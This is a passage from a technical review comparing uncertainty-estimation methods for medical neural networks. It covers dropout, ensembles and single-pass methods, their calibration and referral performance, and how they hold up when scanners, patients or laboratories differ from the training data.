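Some methods estimate uncertainty without repeated training or repeated passes. Tangsali and colleagues replaced the last layer of their network with a Gaussian process, which compares the features of a new input with a set of learned reference points. It needed one training run, one stored model and one pass per car. Before any rescaling, its 95% intervals covered 90% of the true values, far more than those of dropout or the ensemble. Most of the width of its intervals came from an added estimate of the remaining error, which the dropout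 and ensemble versions lacked. For estate cars, its AUC was 0.72, between those of dropout and the ensemble. But on wing sections at unfamiliar angles, its prediction error rose by about three quarters, compared with about a fifth for an ordinary network.

Other single-pass methods also measure how far an input lies from the training data. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a simple probability distribution to the network's internal features and treats inputs in sparse regions as unfamiliar. Spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes (SNGP) combine a Gaussian process output with limits on the network's weights, so that different inputs stay apart in its internal features. Gillis and Trappenberg write that SNGP matches an ensemble's quality with close to the computation of one pass. In Klein's digit results, however, SNGP had a lower AUC for unfamiliar images (0.947) than an ensemble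 of five networks (0.990), while DDU had a higher one (0.998).

Saving computation is no advantage if the uncertainty score carries little information. Güneş built learned variances into a network for medical images and calculated the uncertainty directly, which raised the prediction time from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds. But on 17,778 abdominal CT images, the new epistemic score had a correlation of only 0.01 with errors, while the network's ordinary softmax confidence, which needs no extra computation, had a correlation of −0.53. The new score did separate CT images from photographs of skin with an AUC of 0.978, but this has little practical value because hospitals can usually distinguish the two without a neural network.

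A method that avoids sampling can still be slow. The Probabilistic Forward Pass, another method Klein tested, carries a mean and a variance through every layer instead of drawing samples. For ten images on the A72, it took 10.0 milliseconds, about 120 times faster than the 30-sample version but 13 times slower than an ordinary network.

### When dropout is cheaper than an ensemble

Dropout takes less total computation than an ensemble when training accounts for most of the total. This requires a large network, fewer patients per network version than the break-even number, and a developer who has not already trained several networks or needed a long search for the dropout rate. Most single hospitals probably have few enough patients, but national screening services may not. Projects that keep their cross-validation networks already have an ensemble. Dropout has no clear computational advantage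 over shared-trunk ensembles and single-pass methods, which also need about one training run but far fewer passes.

The total also combines training, which the manufacturer usually pays for, with prediction, which the hospital may pay for. With 30 passes for dropout and five for the ensemble, dropout requires six times as much computation from the hospital for every patient, whether or not the total has reached the break-even point. In the illustrative example, 200 patients a day would require five minutes of GPU time with dropout and 50 seconds with the ensemble, so the difference would hardly matter to the hospital. The 400 extra GPU-hours needed to train an ensemble for every new version could matter more to the manufacturer. A hospital that has bought a finished network usually lacks the training data to build an ensemble, so dropout may be one of its few options, provided that the network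 was trained with it.

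## Does the uncertainty pick out the cases the model gets wrong?

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) argued for using Monte Carlo dropout in medicine. They tested it on detecting diabetic retinopathy in public retinal photographs, with 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. They ran each test photograph through the network several times and took the standard deviation of the outputs as the uncertainty. They then removed the most uncertain photographs, as if referring them to a clinician, and measured the AUC on the rest.

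The table shows results for two networks. The researchers' own network had dropout after every convolutional layer, a layer that scans an image for local patterns. JFnet, an existing network that had scored well in a public competition, had dropout only near the output.

| Network and task | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own network, any retinopathy | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
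| Own network, moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| JFnet, any retinopathy | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| JFnet, moderate or worse | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

Referring 20% of the photographs raised the AUC for any retinopathy from 0.889 to 0.908, and accuracy from about 87% to at least 90%. Depending on the network and the task, referring up to 20% was enough to meet the UK screening programme's minimum standard of correctly classifying 85% of diseased and 80% of healthy cases. But JFnet reached an AUC of 0.911 for any retinopathy without any referrals. It has more information because it combines photographs of both eyes, and this helped about as much as referring 20% of the photographs.

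Photographs of patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, whom a doctor would want to examine again anyway, were also more likely to be referred as uncertain. With the cut-off at a standard deviation of 0.2, they made up nearly 20% of the referred photographs and about 8% of the others. The network processed each eye separately, without access to the other eye's diagnosis.

### The plain output as a rival

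Sampling is worthwhile only if it works better than the plain output, the probability from a single pass with dropout off. The entropy of that probability is also an uncertainty score and requires no extra passes. In the retinal study, it improved the AUC less than dropout uncertainty did. For detecting any retinopathy, it did worse than random referral until the referral rate reached about 30%. A Gaussian process fitted to the network's last hidden layer also did worse than dropout. However, the fitting method Leibig and colleagues preferred had failed to converge, and they suspected that the cruder method they used instead had made the uncertainty estimates worse.

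Leibig and colleagues concluded that the plain probabilities were miscalibrated. A result worse than random doesn't prove this, because the AUC can fall when a perfectly calibrated model refers its most uncertain cases. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups, and its probabilities are exactly right:

| Predicted probability | Patients | Patients with the disease | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
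| 10% | 700 | 70 | 0.325 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 0.673 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 0.199 |

Referring the most uncertain 20% removes the middle group. Accuracy rises from 84.5% to 90.6%, but the AUC falls from 0.804 to 0.784, whereas random referral would leave it at about 0.804. The AUC falls because the middle group included 80 diseased patients whom the model had correctly ranked above most of the healthy ones. Without them, the 70 diseased patients with a predicted probability of 10% make up a larger share of the remaining diseased patients.

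Detecting any retinopathy resembles this example, since about 73% of the photographs showed no disease and mild disease is easy to miss. The AUC may therefore make the plain output look weaker than it is for a clinic that cares about accuracy at a fixed threshold. Dropout still did better on the same measure. The entropy of its averaged probability worked about as well as the standard deviation, so the advantage did not depend on directly measuring how much the passes disagreed, and averaging them had already improved the ranking of the cases.

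### Whether sampling improves the probabilities

Later comparisons have mostly tested the plain output on calibration and on the AUC for the disease itself. In *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026) predicted four outcomes of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Two were side effects six months after treatment (difficulty swallowing and dry mouth), with 964 patients for development and 241 for testing. The other two were survival and tumour control at two years, with 255 patients for development and 85 for testing.

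The study compared the plain network with 50 dropout passes, an ensemble of ten networks, and test-time augmentation. Test-time augmentation runs one network with fixed weights on 50 altered versions of a patient's data, for instance with the images rotated or flipped. It therefore measures sensitivity to the input, not uncertainty about the weights.

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* includes a similar comparison for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, using 25-second optical pulse recordings from the wrist. The table gives both studies' results. Both studies used the adaptive calibration error, a version of the expected calibration error that adjusts the bins so that none is nearly empty.

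| Outcome | AUC: plain | AUC: dropout | AUC: ensemble | Calibration error: plain | Calibration error: dropout | Calibration error: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 8% | 7% | 12% |
| Dry mouth | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Two-year survival | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 13% | 10% | 12% |
| Tumour control | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 16% | 21% | 18% |
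| Atrial fibrillation, smaller network | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 12.2% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Atrial fibrillation, larger network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 10.0% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

For radiotherapy, neither dropout nor the ensemble consistently beat the plain output. Dropout had a lower calibration error for two outcomes and a higher one for the other two. Test-time augmentation significantly reduced the AUC for difficulty swallowing, to 0.80. MacRae and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to alter such mixed data realistically. Random noise may imitate a scanner's errors, but it makes less sense on a radiation dose map and none on clinical records.

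For atrial fibrillation, dropout and the ensemble both beat the plain output, but recalibration did at least as well. Venn-ABERS, which adjusts probabilities using separate labelled cases, had errors of 7.0% and 6.3% for the two networks. Its AUCs were the same as the plain network's, which suggests that it adjusted the plain output. Isotonic regression, which replaces predicted probabilities with observed frequencies while keeping their order, reduced dropout's error to 5.7% and 7.5%.

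Recalibration with isotonic regression had a side effect in the smaller network with dropout. The share of atrial fibrillation recordings that the model classified correctly fell from 54% to 36%, while the share for normal recordings rose from 86% to 95%. A clinic that noticed the change could reverse much of it by lowering the decision threshold. The 15,377 test recordings also came from only 24 people, five of them without atrial fibrillation. Recordings from the same person resemble each other, so the results are less certain than they would be with 15,377 independent recordings.

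Laksara and Thayasivam (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, abandoned dropout because of its poor calibration. They used X-rays from a public collection of 112,120 to detect 14 chest diseases. With one dropout layer before the final layer and 30 passes, the average AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.847 for the plain network, and they reported an expected calibration error of 76%. An ensemble of nine networks had an AUC of 0.856 and a calibration error of 7.3%.

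The expected calibration error of 76% for dropout is either a miscalculation or based on a different definition from the usual one. Under the usual definition, the error cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, because averaging within bins lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). It was 0.063 for dropout, so the expected calibration error could be at most 25%.

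Dropout's AUC was about 0.01 lower than the plain output's, but Laksara and Thayasivam give no calibration error for the plain network. The comparison with the ensemble is also uneven. They chose its nine members from 14 trained networks, partly by how well each did on the test set, and the members differed in design and training loss as well as in their random starts. The study is therefore better evidence for their choice of a varied ensemble than for any general conclusion about dropout.

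Keerthana and Hussain (2026), in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, found that dropout made calibration worse by one measure and better by another. Their network assigned patient records to five groups, such as sickle-cell disease, from 12 items including blood measurements and gene activity. The researchers could not establish whether the dataset's 1,000 records came from real patients. On 150 test records, 100 dropout passes raised the expected calibration error from 5.0% to 7.6% but improved the negative log-likelihood from 0.445 to 0.370.

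Simpler models did better on this dataset. In cross-validation, the network was 94.3% accurate, compared with 95.5% for a random forest and 95.3% for a support vector machine. The researchers had not tuned any of the models thoroughly. On the test records, the support vector machine also had a lower calibration error (2.4%) and a lower negative log-likelihood (0.350) than dropout. Reducing the dropout rate from 0.3 to 0.1 lowered the network's calibration error to 2.2%, so the chosen rate accounted for much of dropout's disadvantage.

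### Whether it finds the errors

The radiotherapy and genetic studies also tested referral. Removing the most uncertain half of the patients raised accuracy for difficulty swallowing from 80% to over 90%, with either dropout or the ensemble. Both methods also raised accuracy for the other three outcomes. Test-time augmentation gave mixed results for the side effects.

The rise for difficulty swallowing is less impressive than it looks. About 22% of the patients had this side effect, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would be right about 78% of the time. Patients with a predicted risk near 50% are the most uncertain, and removing them probably leaves mainly low-risk patients, for whom "no" is nearly always correct. Using the plain output to choose whom to remove could exclude many of the same patients, but MacRae and colleagues report no referral test for it, so their study does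 not show whether sampling helped.

In the genetic study, the network made ten errors on the 150 test records. Keerthana and Hussain divided the records into thirds by predictive entropy and found three errors in the most certain third, one in the middle and six in the most uncertain. Dropout therefore flagged errors to some extent, but if entropy were unrelated to errors, the most uncertain third would still contain six or more of the ten about 7% of the time.

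Referring the most uncertain third of cases would raise accuracy on the rest from 93.3% to 96%, but referring two thirds would lower it to 94%, because three errors were among the most certain predictions. Keerthana and Hussain also averaged the error rate of the remaining cases over all possible referral rates and got 0.0662. Random referral would give about 0.0667, the overall error rate, so by this measure dropout was barely better than chance. They published no curve of error against referral rate for the plain output, so it is again unclear whether dropout picks out errors better than the plain output does.

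Hauke and colleagues came closer to answering this directly. On chest radiographs, adding the spread of predictions across dropout passes to the predicted probability's distance from 50% improved error detection only slightly. The gain may have been small because dropout mostly identified borderline cases, which the distance from 50% already identifies.

Experiments with more training data fit this explanation. Variance and mutual information should fall as the training set grows if they measure epistemic uncertainty, though predictive entropy need not. When MacRae and colleagues enlarged the training set in steps, none of the three measures fell for dropout. Variance and mutual information fell for the ensemble, but only for dry mouth. In the genetic study, average predictive entropy rose from 0.519 to 0.613 nats as the training set grew fourfold.

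### Why calibration, error ranking and accuracy come apart

Calibration depends on the size of the probabilities. Error ranking depends only on their order, and accuracy only on which side of the threshold they fall. Take three models, each tested on 100 patients:

- Model 1 classifies 80 patients correctly and gives every prediction a confidence of 80%.
- Model 2 also classifies 80 correctly. Its confidence is 99% when it is right and 97% when it is wrong.
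- Model 3 classifies 90 correctly and gives every prediction a confidence of 99%.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUC for finding errors | Accuracy after 20% referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 0.5 | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 18.6% | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 9% | 0.5 | 90% |

Model 1 is perfectly calibrated but does not help the clinic choose whom to refer. Model 2 has the worst calibration, yet referring its 20 least confident predictions removes every error. Model 3 is the most accurate if the clinic refers few or no patients, but Model 2 is more accurate from 12 referrals onwards.

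Averaging over passes usually makes a network less confident. This improves calibration if the plain network was overconfident, as it was for atrial fibrillation, but can worsen it otherwise. In the genetic study, average confidence with dropout was 86%, while accuracy was 93%. The network had become underconfident, which accounts for most of its calibration error.

The negative log-likelihood improved at the same time because a few confident errors can account for most of it. If the plain network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.1%, that patient adds 6.9 to the total. If averaging raises the probability to 5%, the patient adds only 3.0. Reductions like this can outweigh small increases for the 140 patients whom the network classified correctly.

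Temperature scaling can correct calibration without improving referral. With two classes, it moves all the probabilities towards or away from 50% but keeps their order. A clinic that refers the 20% of patients with probabilities closest to 50% would therefore refer the same patients before and after scaling. Scaling would change who is referred only if the clinic referred everyone below a fixed confidence, such as 90%.

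### How firm are the rankings?

Most of these comparisons are undecided because the test sets are small. In the radiotherapy study, the AUC for survival was 0.74 with dropout (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.88) and 0.71 with the plain network (0.57 to 0.84), a difference too small to distinguish the two methods with 85 patients. A small training set adds more error, because a different sample of patients would have produced different networks.

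Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured this second effect. They compared six methods on one synthetic and four real datasets, none of them medical, in which the task was to predict a number. For each training size from 30 to 500 examples, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each, and tested it on the same held-out data. They scored the predictions with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a predicted distribution lies from the actual outcome. A statistical model of the scores then gave the probability that dropout was better on average than an ensemble:

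| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Movement of a robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hydrodynamics of yachts | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

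Values near 0.5, as for the concrete dataset with 200 examples, mean that even 50 repetitions were not enough to tell which method was better. Values near 0 or 1 show a real difference, but which method was better depended on the dataset and, for buildings, also on the amount of data. A hospital therefore can't assume that the better method in a published ranking will also be better on its own patients, even if the ranking is statistically solid.

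A method that is clearly better on average may also fail to come out ahead in a single study. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout was almost certainly better on average, but Zhan and colleagues calculated that it would come out ahead in only 72% of new experiments of the same size. Raising this to 80% required at least 200 examples.

In *A Tale of Two Variances*, the same group (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined how misleading a single training run can be, again repeating each experiment 50 times, on six datasets with numerical outcomes. On data about bicycle hire in Seoul, with 100 training examples, the score from one run of a plain network typically differed from the 50-run average by 94% of that average, and only 5.9% of runs came within 10% of it. With dropout, the typical difference on the same data stayed below 20% at every training size.

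The plain networks had an extra output that predicted the noise for each case, and the usual way of training this output appeared to cause much of the instability. A modified training loss largely removed the instability. The researchers repeated the test on four classification datasets and found no such peaks. Their warning therefore applies more to models that predict a quantity, such as tumour volume or blood pressure, than to models that choose a diagnosis.

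Rankings also depend on the task used to evaluate uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods, including dropout, ensembles, SWAG and a last-layer Laplace approximation, on images that many people had labelled. If 30 of 50 people call a blurred animal a cat, the best possible prediction is a 60% probability of "cat". A model's regret is its extra error compared with that prediction. More knowledge could remove this error, so regret is one way to define epistemic uncertainty, and repeated labels make it measurable.

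CIFAR-10H is a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each. On this set, the methods' ranking for identifying regret was almost unrelated to their rankings for detecting unfamiliar images (correlations of 0.18 and 0.04 for two kinds of unfamiliar image) and for choosing new examples to label (0.18). It agreed closely with their ranking for selective prediction (0.96). On a set of tree photographs, however, the correlation between the regret and selective prediction rankings was only 0.25 for networks trained on the full range of human labels, although repeating the regret test with another random start gave a similar ranking.

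Paplhám and colleagues also proved which score is best for referral if the true uncertainties are known:

score = (1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × epistemic uncertainty

The weight λ ranges from ½, which counts the two kinds of uncertainty equally and leaves the fewest errors among the cases the model decides, to 1, which is right if the aim is to remove only the errors a better model could avoid. A clinic that wants the fewest wrong predictions should therefore rank patients by total uncertainty, as Band and colleagues' retinal benchmark does. Mutual information would be the wrong score for this clinic even if it measured epistemic uncertainty perfectly. In the radiotherapy study it was also the least stable of the three measures, partly because it is a small difference between two entropies and random variation between passes can easily obscure it.

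The ranking of the methods by regret was unstable on QualityMRI, a dataset of MRI scans. The rankings from two random starts had a correlation of 0.02. A hospital that compares methods on a small set of scans should therefore train each method several times and check that the same one ranks first each time before choosing it.

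## What happens when patients, scanners or clinics differ from the training data?

The medical referral tests described so far mostly used test patients from the same source as the training patients, but a hospital that buys a model usually has different cameras and patients. Band and colleagues designed their 2022 retinal benchmark to measure how reliable uncertainty scores remain after such a change. Its networks are old by current standards, but it is a useful reference point because it tested dropout, ensembles and several other methods on the same images.

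### Trained in the United States, tested in India

Band and colleagues trained every method on the American photographs, then tested it on 42,670 more from the same source and on 2,929 from India. The Indian photographs were noisier, with blur, dim backgrounds and artefacts around the edge of the retina. Each sampling method used five weight samples per network, and each ensemble contained three networks. They repeated everything with six random starts. For the main results, they chose settings such as the dropout rate using only American photographs, as a developer would have to do without knowing where the model will be used.

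The table shows the results at three referral rates. The mean-field rows are mean-field variational inference.

| Method | US AUC, none referred | India AUC, none referred | India AUC, 50% referred | India AUC, 70% referred | India accuracy, none referred | India accuracy, 50% referred | India accuracy, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.874 | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
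| Dropout | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Mean-field | 0.833 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Dropout ensemble | 0.925 | 0.941 | 0.868 | 0.623 | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Mean-field ensemble | 0.854 | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.942 | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

On the American photographs, a single dropout network had a higher AUC than an ensemble of three ordinary networks. Referring 70% of the photographs raised the dropout network's AUC from 0.914 to 0.974 and its accuracy from 90.9% to 98.1%.

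On the Indian photographs, the same referral rate reduced dropout's AUC from 0.940 to 0.653. Among the 30% of photographs with the lowest uncertainty, 11.8% of the network's answers were wrong. The error rate across all the photographs was 13.2%, so random referral would have done almost as well. On the American photographs, the error rate among the least uncertain 30% was 1.9%, so a hospital relying on that figure would have seen about six times as many errors as it expected.

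Mean-field variational inference had one of the lowest AUCs on the American photographs, but its uncertainty was much more useful on the Indian ones. Referring the most uncertain half of the Indian photographs cut its error rate from 15.9% to 7.9%. A developer who compared the methods only on American data would have chosen dropout over mean-field variational inference, even though the latter performed better after the change to Indian data.

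Dropout's result is probably not due to too few samples, because the dropout ensemble used 15 weight samples in total and did no better after referral than a single dropout network. A deep ensemble, which averaged three ordinary networks, made referral considerably more effective than a single ordinary network did, at least up to a referral rate of 50%. At higher rates the deep ensemble's accuracy fell, so errors were more common among its most certain 30% of answers than among its most certain half.

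### How the AUC can fall while accuracy rises

As an earlier example showed, referral can raise a model's accuracy but lower its AUC, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. AUC can fall much further when the network confidently classifies a group of diseased eyes as healthy. The invented example below, with 1,000 photographs, gives figures close to dropout's.

| Predicted probability | Photographs | With sight-threatening disease | Entropy | Referred at a rate of 70% |
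|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 285 | 35 | 0.056 | No |
| 10% | 250 | 10 | 0.325 | Yes |
| 40% | 150 | 75 | 0.673 | Yes |
| 90% | 300 | 290 | 0.325 | Yes |
| 99% | 15 | 15 | 0.056 | No |

With a threshold of 50%, the model classifies 870 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, and its AUC is 0.907. After referral, it classifies the remaining 300 photographs and gets 265 right, so its accuracy rises from 87% to 88.3%, but its AUC falls to 0.65.

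The 35 diseased eyes with a predicted probability of 1% cause the fall. They make up 8% of the diseased eyes before referral and 70% of those remaining afterwards, and the model can't distinguish them from the 250 healthy eyes with the same probability. Accuracy barely drops because the model classifies those 250 healthy eyes correctly.

Other arrangements could produce the same numbers. In this benchmark, the accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the falling AUC, because referring the most uncertain 70% of cases should have removed a good share of the errors but hardly did.

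The AUC without referral did not reveal this, as it was higher for the Indian photographs than for the American ones with every method. Nearly all the methods met the British screening standard for sensitivity and specificity on the Indian photographs, but only the two dropout versions met it on the American ones. A hospital that validated the model in the usual way, by calculating the AUC on its own patients, would have concluded that the model had transferred well. The model did still rank the patients well overall, but the problem was among its most confident predictions, which no clinician would have reviewed.

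Other measures would have revealed the problem. Dropout's expected calibration error rose from 3% to 9%, and its negative log-likelihood rose from 0.29 to 1.07, worse than the 0.69 obtained by always predicting 50%. Calculating either measure requires labelled local photographs.

The Indian set also contained a different mix of disease severity. To see whether this mattered, Band and colleagues resampled it to match the American proportions. The AUC without referral rose further, and referral worked only slightly better. The likely cause is therefore the cameras, the patients or some other difference between the two sources.

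### More severe disease than in training

A second test used photographs from the same source, but of eyes with more severe disease than those in the training set. The researchers trained the networks on 33,545 American photographs of eyes with no, mild or moderate retinopathy, then tested them on 3,524 of eyes with severe retinopathy or the most advanced stage, proliferative retinopathy. Every eye in the test set was diseased, so the error rate is the share of eyes whose disease the model missed.

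The next table compares the two shifts. It gives each method's error rate on all the photographs and on the half with its most certain predictions, as well as the AUC of predictive entropy for recognising unfamiliar photographs. Radial mean-field inference is a variant that draws its random weights differently.

| Method | Errors in India: all, then most certain half | Errors in severe disease: all, then most certain half | Recognising Indian photographs (AUC) | Recognising severe disease (AUC) |
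|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 13.8%, 12.4% | 25.6%, 6.8% | 0.376 | 0.440 |
| Dropout | 13.2%, 11.9% | 13.6%, 0.5% | 0.376 | 0.349 |
| Mean-field | 15.9%, 7.9% | 28.5%, 13.3% | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| Deep ensemble | 12.5%, 7.6% | 25.5%, 10.2% | 0.417 | 0.568 |
| Radial mean-field ensemble | 31.0%, 20.2% | 45.6%, 42.0% | 0.365 | 0.797 |

Dropout missed about half as many severe cases as the single network or the deep ensemble, and referring half the photographs removed nearly all of its errors. It did not achieve its low error rate by calling almost everyone diseased, which would also have worked on this test. It was also 90.5% accurate on familiar photographs, the best result of any single network.

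Yet dropout was the worst method at identifying severe disease as unfamiliar. Its AUC of 0.349 means that it usually assigned lower uncertainty to severe cases than to familiar photographs. The radial ensemble was the best, with an AUC of 0.797, but it missed 42% of the diseased eyes even among its lower-uncertainty predictions.

These results are consistent because severe retinopathy mostly shows stronger signs of the same kind as moderate disease. A network that has learned those signs should become more certain as they become more obvious, and it will usually be right. The eyes it misses presumably have weaker signs, which put them near the decision boundary, where entropy is high. A clinic that wants to avoid missed disease needs to identify answers that may be wrong, which is a different task from detecting unusual photographs.

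The low entropy on the Indian photographs was harder to justify, because dropout made more errors on them than on the American ones. A hospital monitoring average entropy for a rise would have seen it fall. If the hospital referred patients above a fixed entropy threshold set in the United States, it would probably also have referred a smaller share of them than the developer had planned. Even the best method, mean-field inference, did no better than chance at identifying the Indian photographs as unfamiliar.

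The theorems on uncertainty between clusters of data suggest that dropout might stay confident on unfamiliar inputs. The Indian result is consistent with this but doesn't confirm that dropout's limitation is the cause, because an ordinary network without sampling had the same AUC of 0.376.

### Why a more exact posterior can do worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that approximating the posterior more accurately can make these failures worse. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same, as when a clinic uses a new scanner to image the same disease.

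Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the accurate but computationally demanding reference method for sampling a network's weights. In one study using a standard set of small photographs, averaging the predictions of networks sampled this way was more than five percentage points more accurate than using one ordinary network. When the test photographs were heavily pixelated, the averaged predictions were 44% accurate and the ordinary network's were 69% accurate.

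The cause is weights that the training data do not determine. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same brightness in every training image. If a unit multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, the weights affect its output on those images only through their sum, w₁ + w₂. If the data require a sum of 1, the pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) fit equally well, and the posterior includes both. At a new clinic, a little noise might make the pixels 1.0 and 0.8. The first pair then gives 0.9 and the second 1.2, although both gave 1 when both pixels were 1.0.

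Ordinary training with weight decay avoids the problem by choosing the smallest weights that fit, in this case (0.5, 0.5). A full posterior includes every pair that fits, weighted by the prior, so the difference between the two weights stays as uncertain as it was before training.

Izmailov and colleagues proved this for any linear relation among the inputs. Suppose every training input satisfies

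c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₘxₘ = c₀

for some fixed numbers c, scaled so that their squares sum to 1. If the first layer's weights and biases have independent normal priors with variance α², then for each hidden unit the combination

c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₘwₘ − c₀b

has the posterior N(0, α²), which is identical to its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay sets the same combination to zero. An input that breaks the relation is therefore multiplied by pure prior noise in the Bayesian network and by nothing in the ordinary one. Averaging doesn't cancel the noise, because the signal then passes through a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

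The simplest case is an input that is always zero in the training data. In a well-known set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the data don't constrain the weights attached to them. The same could happen with hospital records. If the training hospital never ordered a certain blood test and its software stored a zero for every patient, a full posterior would leave the weight for that test at its prior spread. At a hospital that entered real values, the model would multiply them by weights drawn at random from the prior.

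To check the explanation, the researchers added noise to the digits along particular directions. The Bayesian average became much less accurate when the noise was along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, but the ordinary network was hardly affected. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. Convolutional networks are vulnerable too, but only when the relation holds within every small patch of the image, because the first layer applies the same weights everywhere. When convolutional networks were trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian average was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network.

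These experiments mostly measured accuracy. They show that averaging over unconstrained weights can make predictions less accurate, but whether the samples disagree enough to serve as a warning is a separate question. The experiments also used small networks and small images because the sampling requires so much computation.

The mechanism does not explain dropout's failure on the Indian photographs. Izmailov and colleagues note that dropout, SWAG, deep ensembles and mean-field inference have generally done well under distribution shift. Dropout, SWAG and ensembles stay close to ordinary trained solutions. Weight decay has already pushed the unused weights in those solutions towards zero, so switching off a unit whose weight is near zero has almost no effect.

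This protection may also keep the method from flagging a change it is robust to. If every dropout pass ignores a feature that never varied in training, variation in that feature won't make their predictions differ, so both the prediction and the reported certainty stay stable. This may have happened with the Indian photographs, but that is conjecture.

To try to fix this problem, the researchers replaced the standard prior for the first layer with one whose covariance is αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is a small constant. This prior tightly constrains the weights in directions in which the training inputs don't vary. It improved accuracy under most distortions and made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles, but the average was still less accurate than a single network on images with altered contrast.

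### New laboratories, mutations and species

Sørensen and colleagues published a more recent comparison of nine methods for sleep scoring in October 2026. The study bears on clinical dropout only indirectly, because the subjects were rodents and dropout was not tested. It is still informative because the shifts were real and every method used the same networks.

The models classified each four-second window of a day-long recording of brain and muscle activity as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The researchers trained them on 169 recordings from normal mice, then tested them on 36 more of the same kind and on five groups that differed from the training data. One group of 28 recordings came from mice with a genetic form of narcolepsy. The other four, with 22 recordings in total, came from outside laboratories and included mutant mice and rats. These laboratories also recorded a different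 type of brain signal in one of the three channels.

The comparison used two network designs, U-Sleep and a CNN-GRU. U-Sleep is a convolutional network adapted from human sleep scoring, while the CNN-GRU adds a component that carries information from one window to the next. Each ensemble had ten networks. The table gives selected results on the shifted groups, with U-Sleep first and the CNN-GRU second in each cell. The last three columns are AUCs for predictive entropy.

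| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Recognising shifted recordings | Detecting artefacts | Detecting scorer disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 84.6%, 86.4% | 7.7%, 7.1% | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.44, 0.54 | 0.76, 0.75 |
| Temperature scaling | 84.6%, 86.4% | 7.2%, 7.1% | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.44, 0.54 | 0.76, 0.75 |
| Mean-field | 85.1%, 87.4% | 10.0%, 8.2% | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.77 |
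| SWAG | 86.7%, 86.8% | 5.5%, 7.0% | 0.82, 0.83 | 0.51, 0.69 | 0.75, 0.74 |
| Langevin dynamics | 86.8%, 87.2% | 6.2%, 6.7% | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.73, 0.76 |
| Deep ensemble | 89.0%, 88.0% | 4.7%, 6.6% | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.51, 0.57 | 0.77, 0.76 |
| MultiSWAG | 88.9%, 86.8% | 4.8%, 7.2% | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.56, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.74 |

Averaging helped more under shift than on familiar recordings. For U-Sleep, a deep ensemble raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on familiar data and by 4.4 on the shifted groups. For the CNN-GRU, the gains were 0.5 and 1.6 points. The multi-basin methods performed best overall, but their advantage depended on the network. With the CNN-GRU, MultiSWAG's accuracy under shift was only 0.4 points above the single network's, and its calibration error was no lower.

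Temperature scaling barely improved on the plain network when the researchers fitted it on recordings from the original laboratory and tested it on recordings from new ones. Its single parameter, fitted at the original laboratory, can't correct overconfidence that arises elsewhere. On data similar to the training data, it had seemed competitive with sampling and needed little computation. The deep ensemble reduced U-Sleep's calibration error from 7.7% to 4.7% without any data from the new laboratories.

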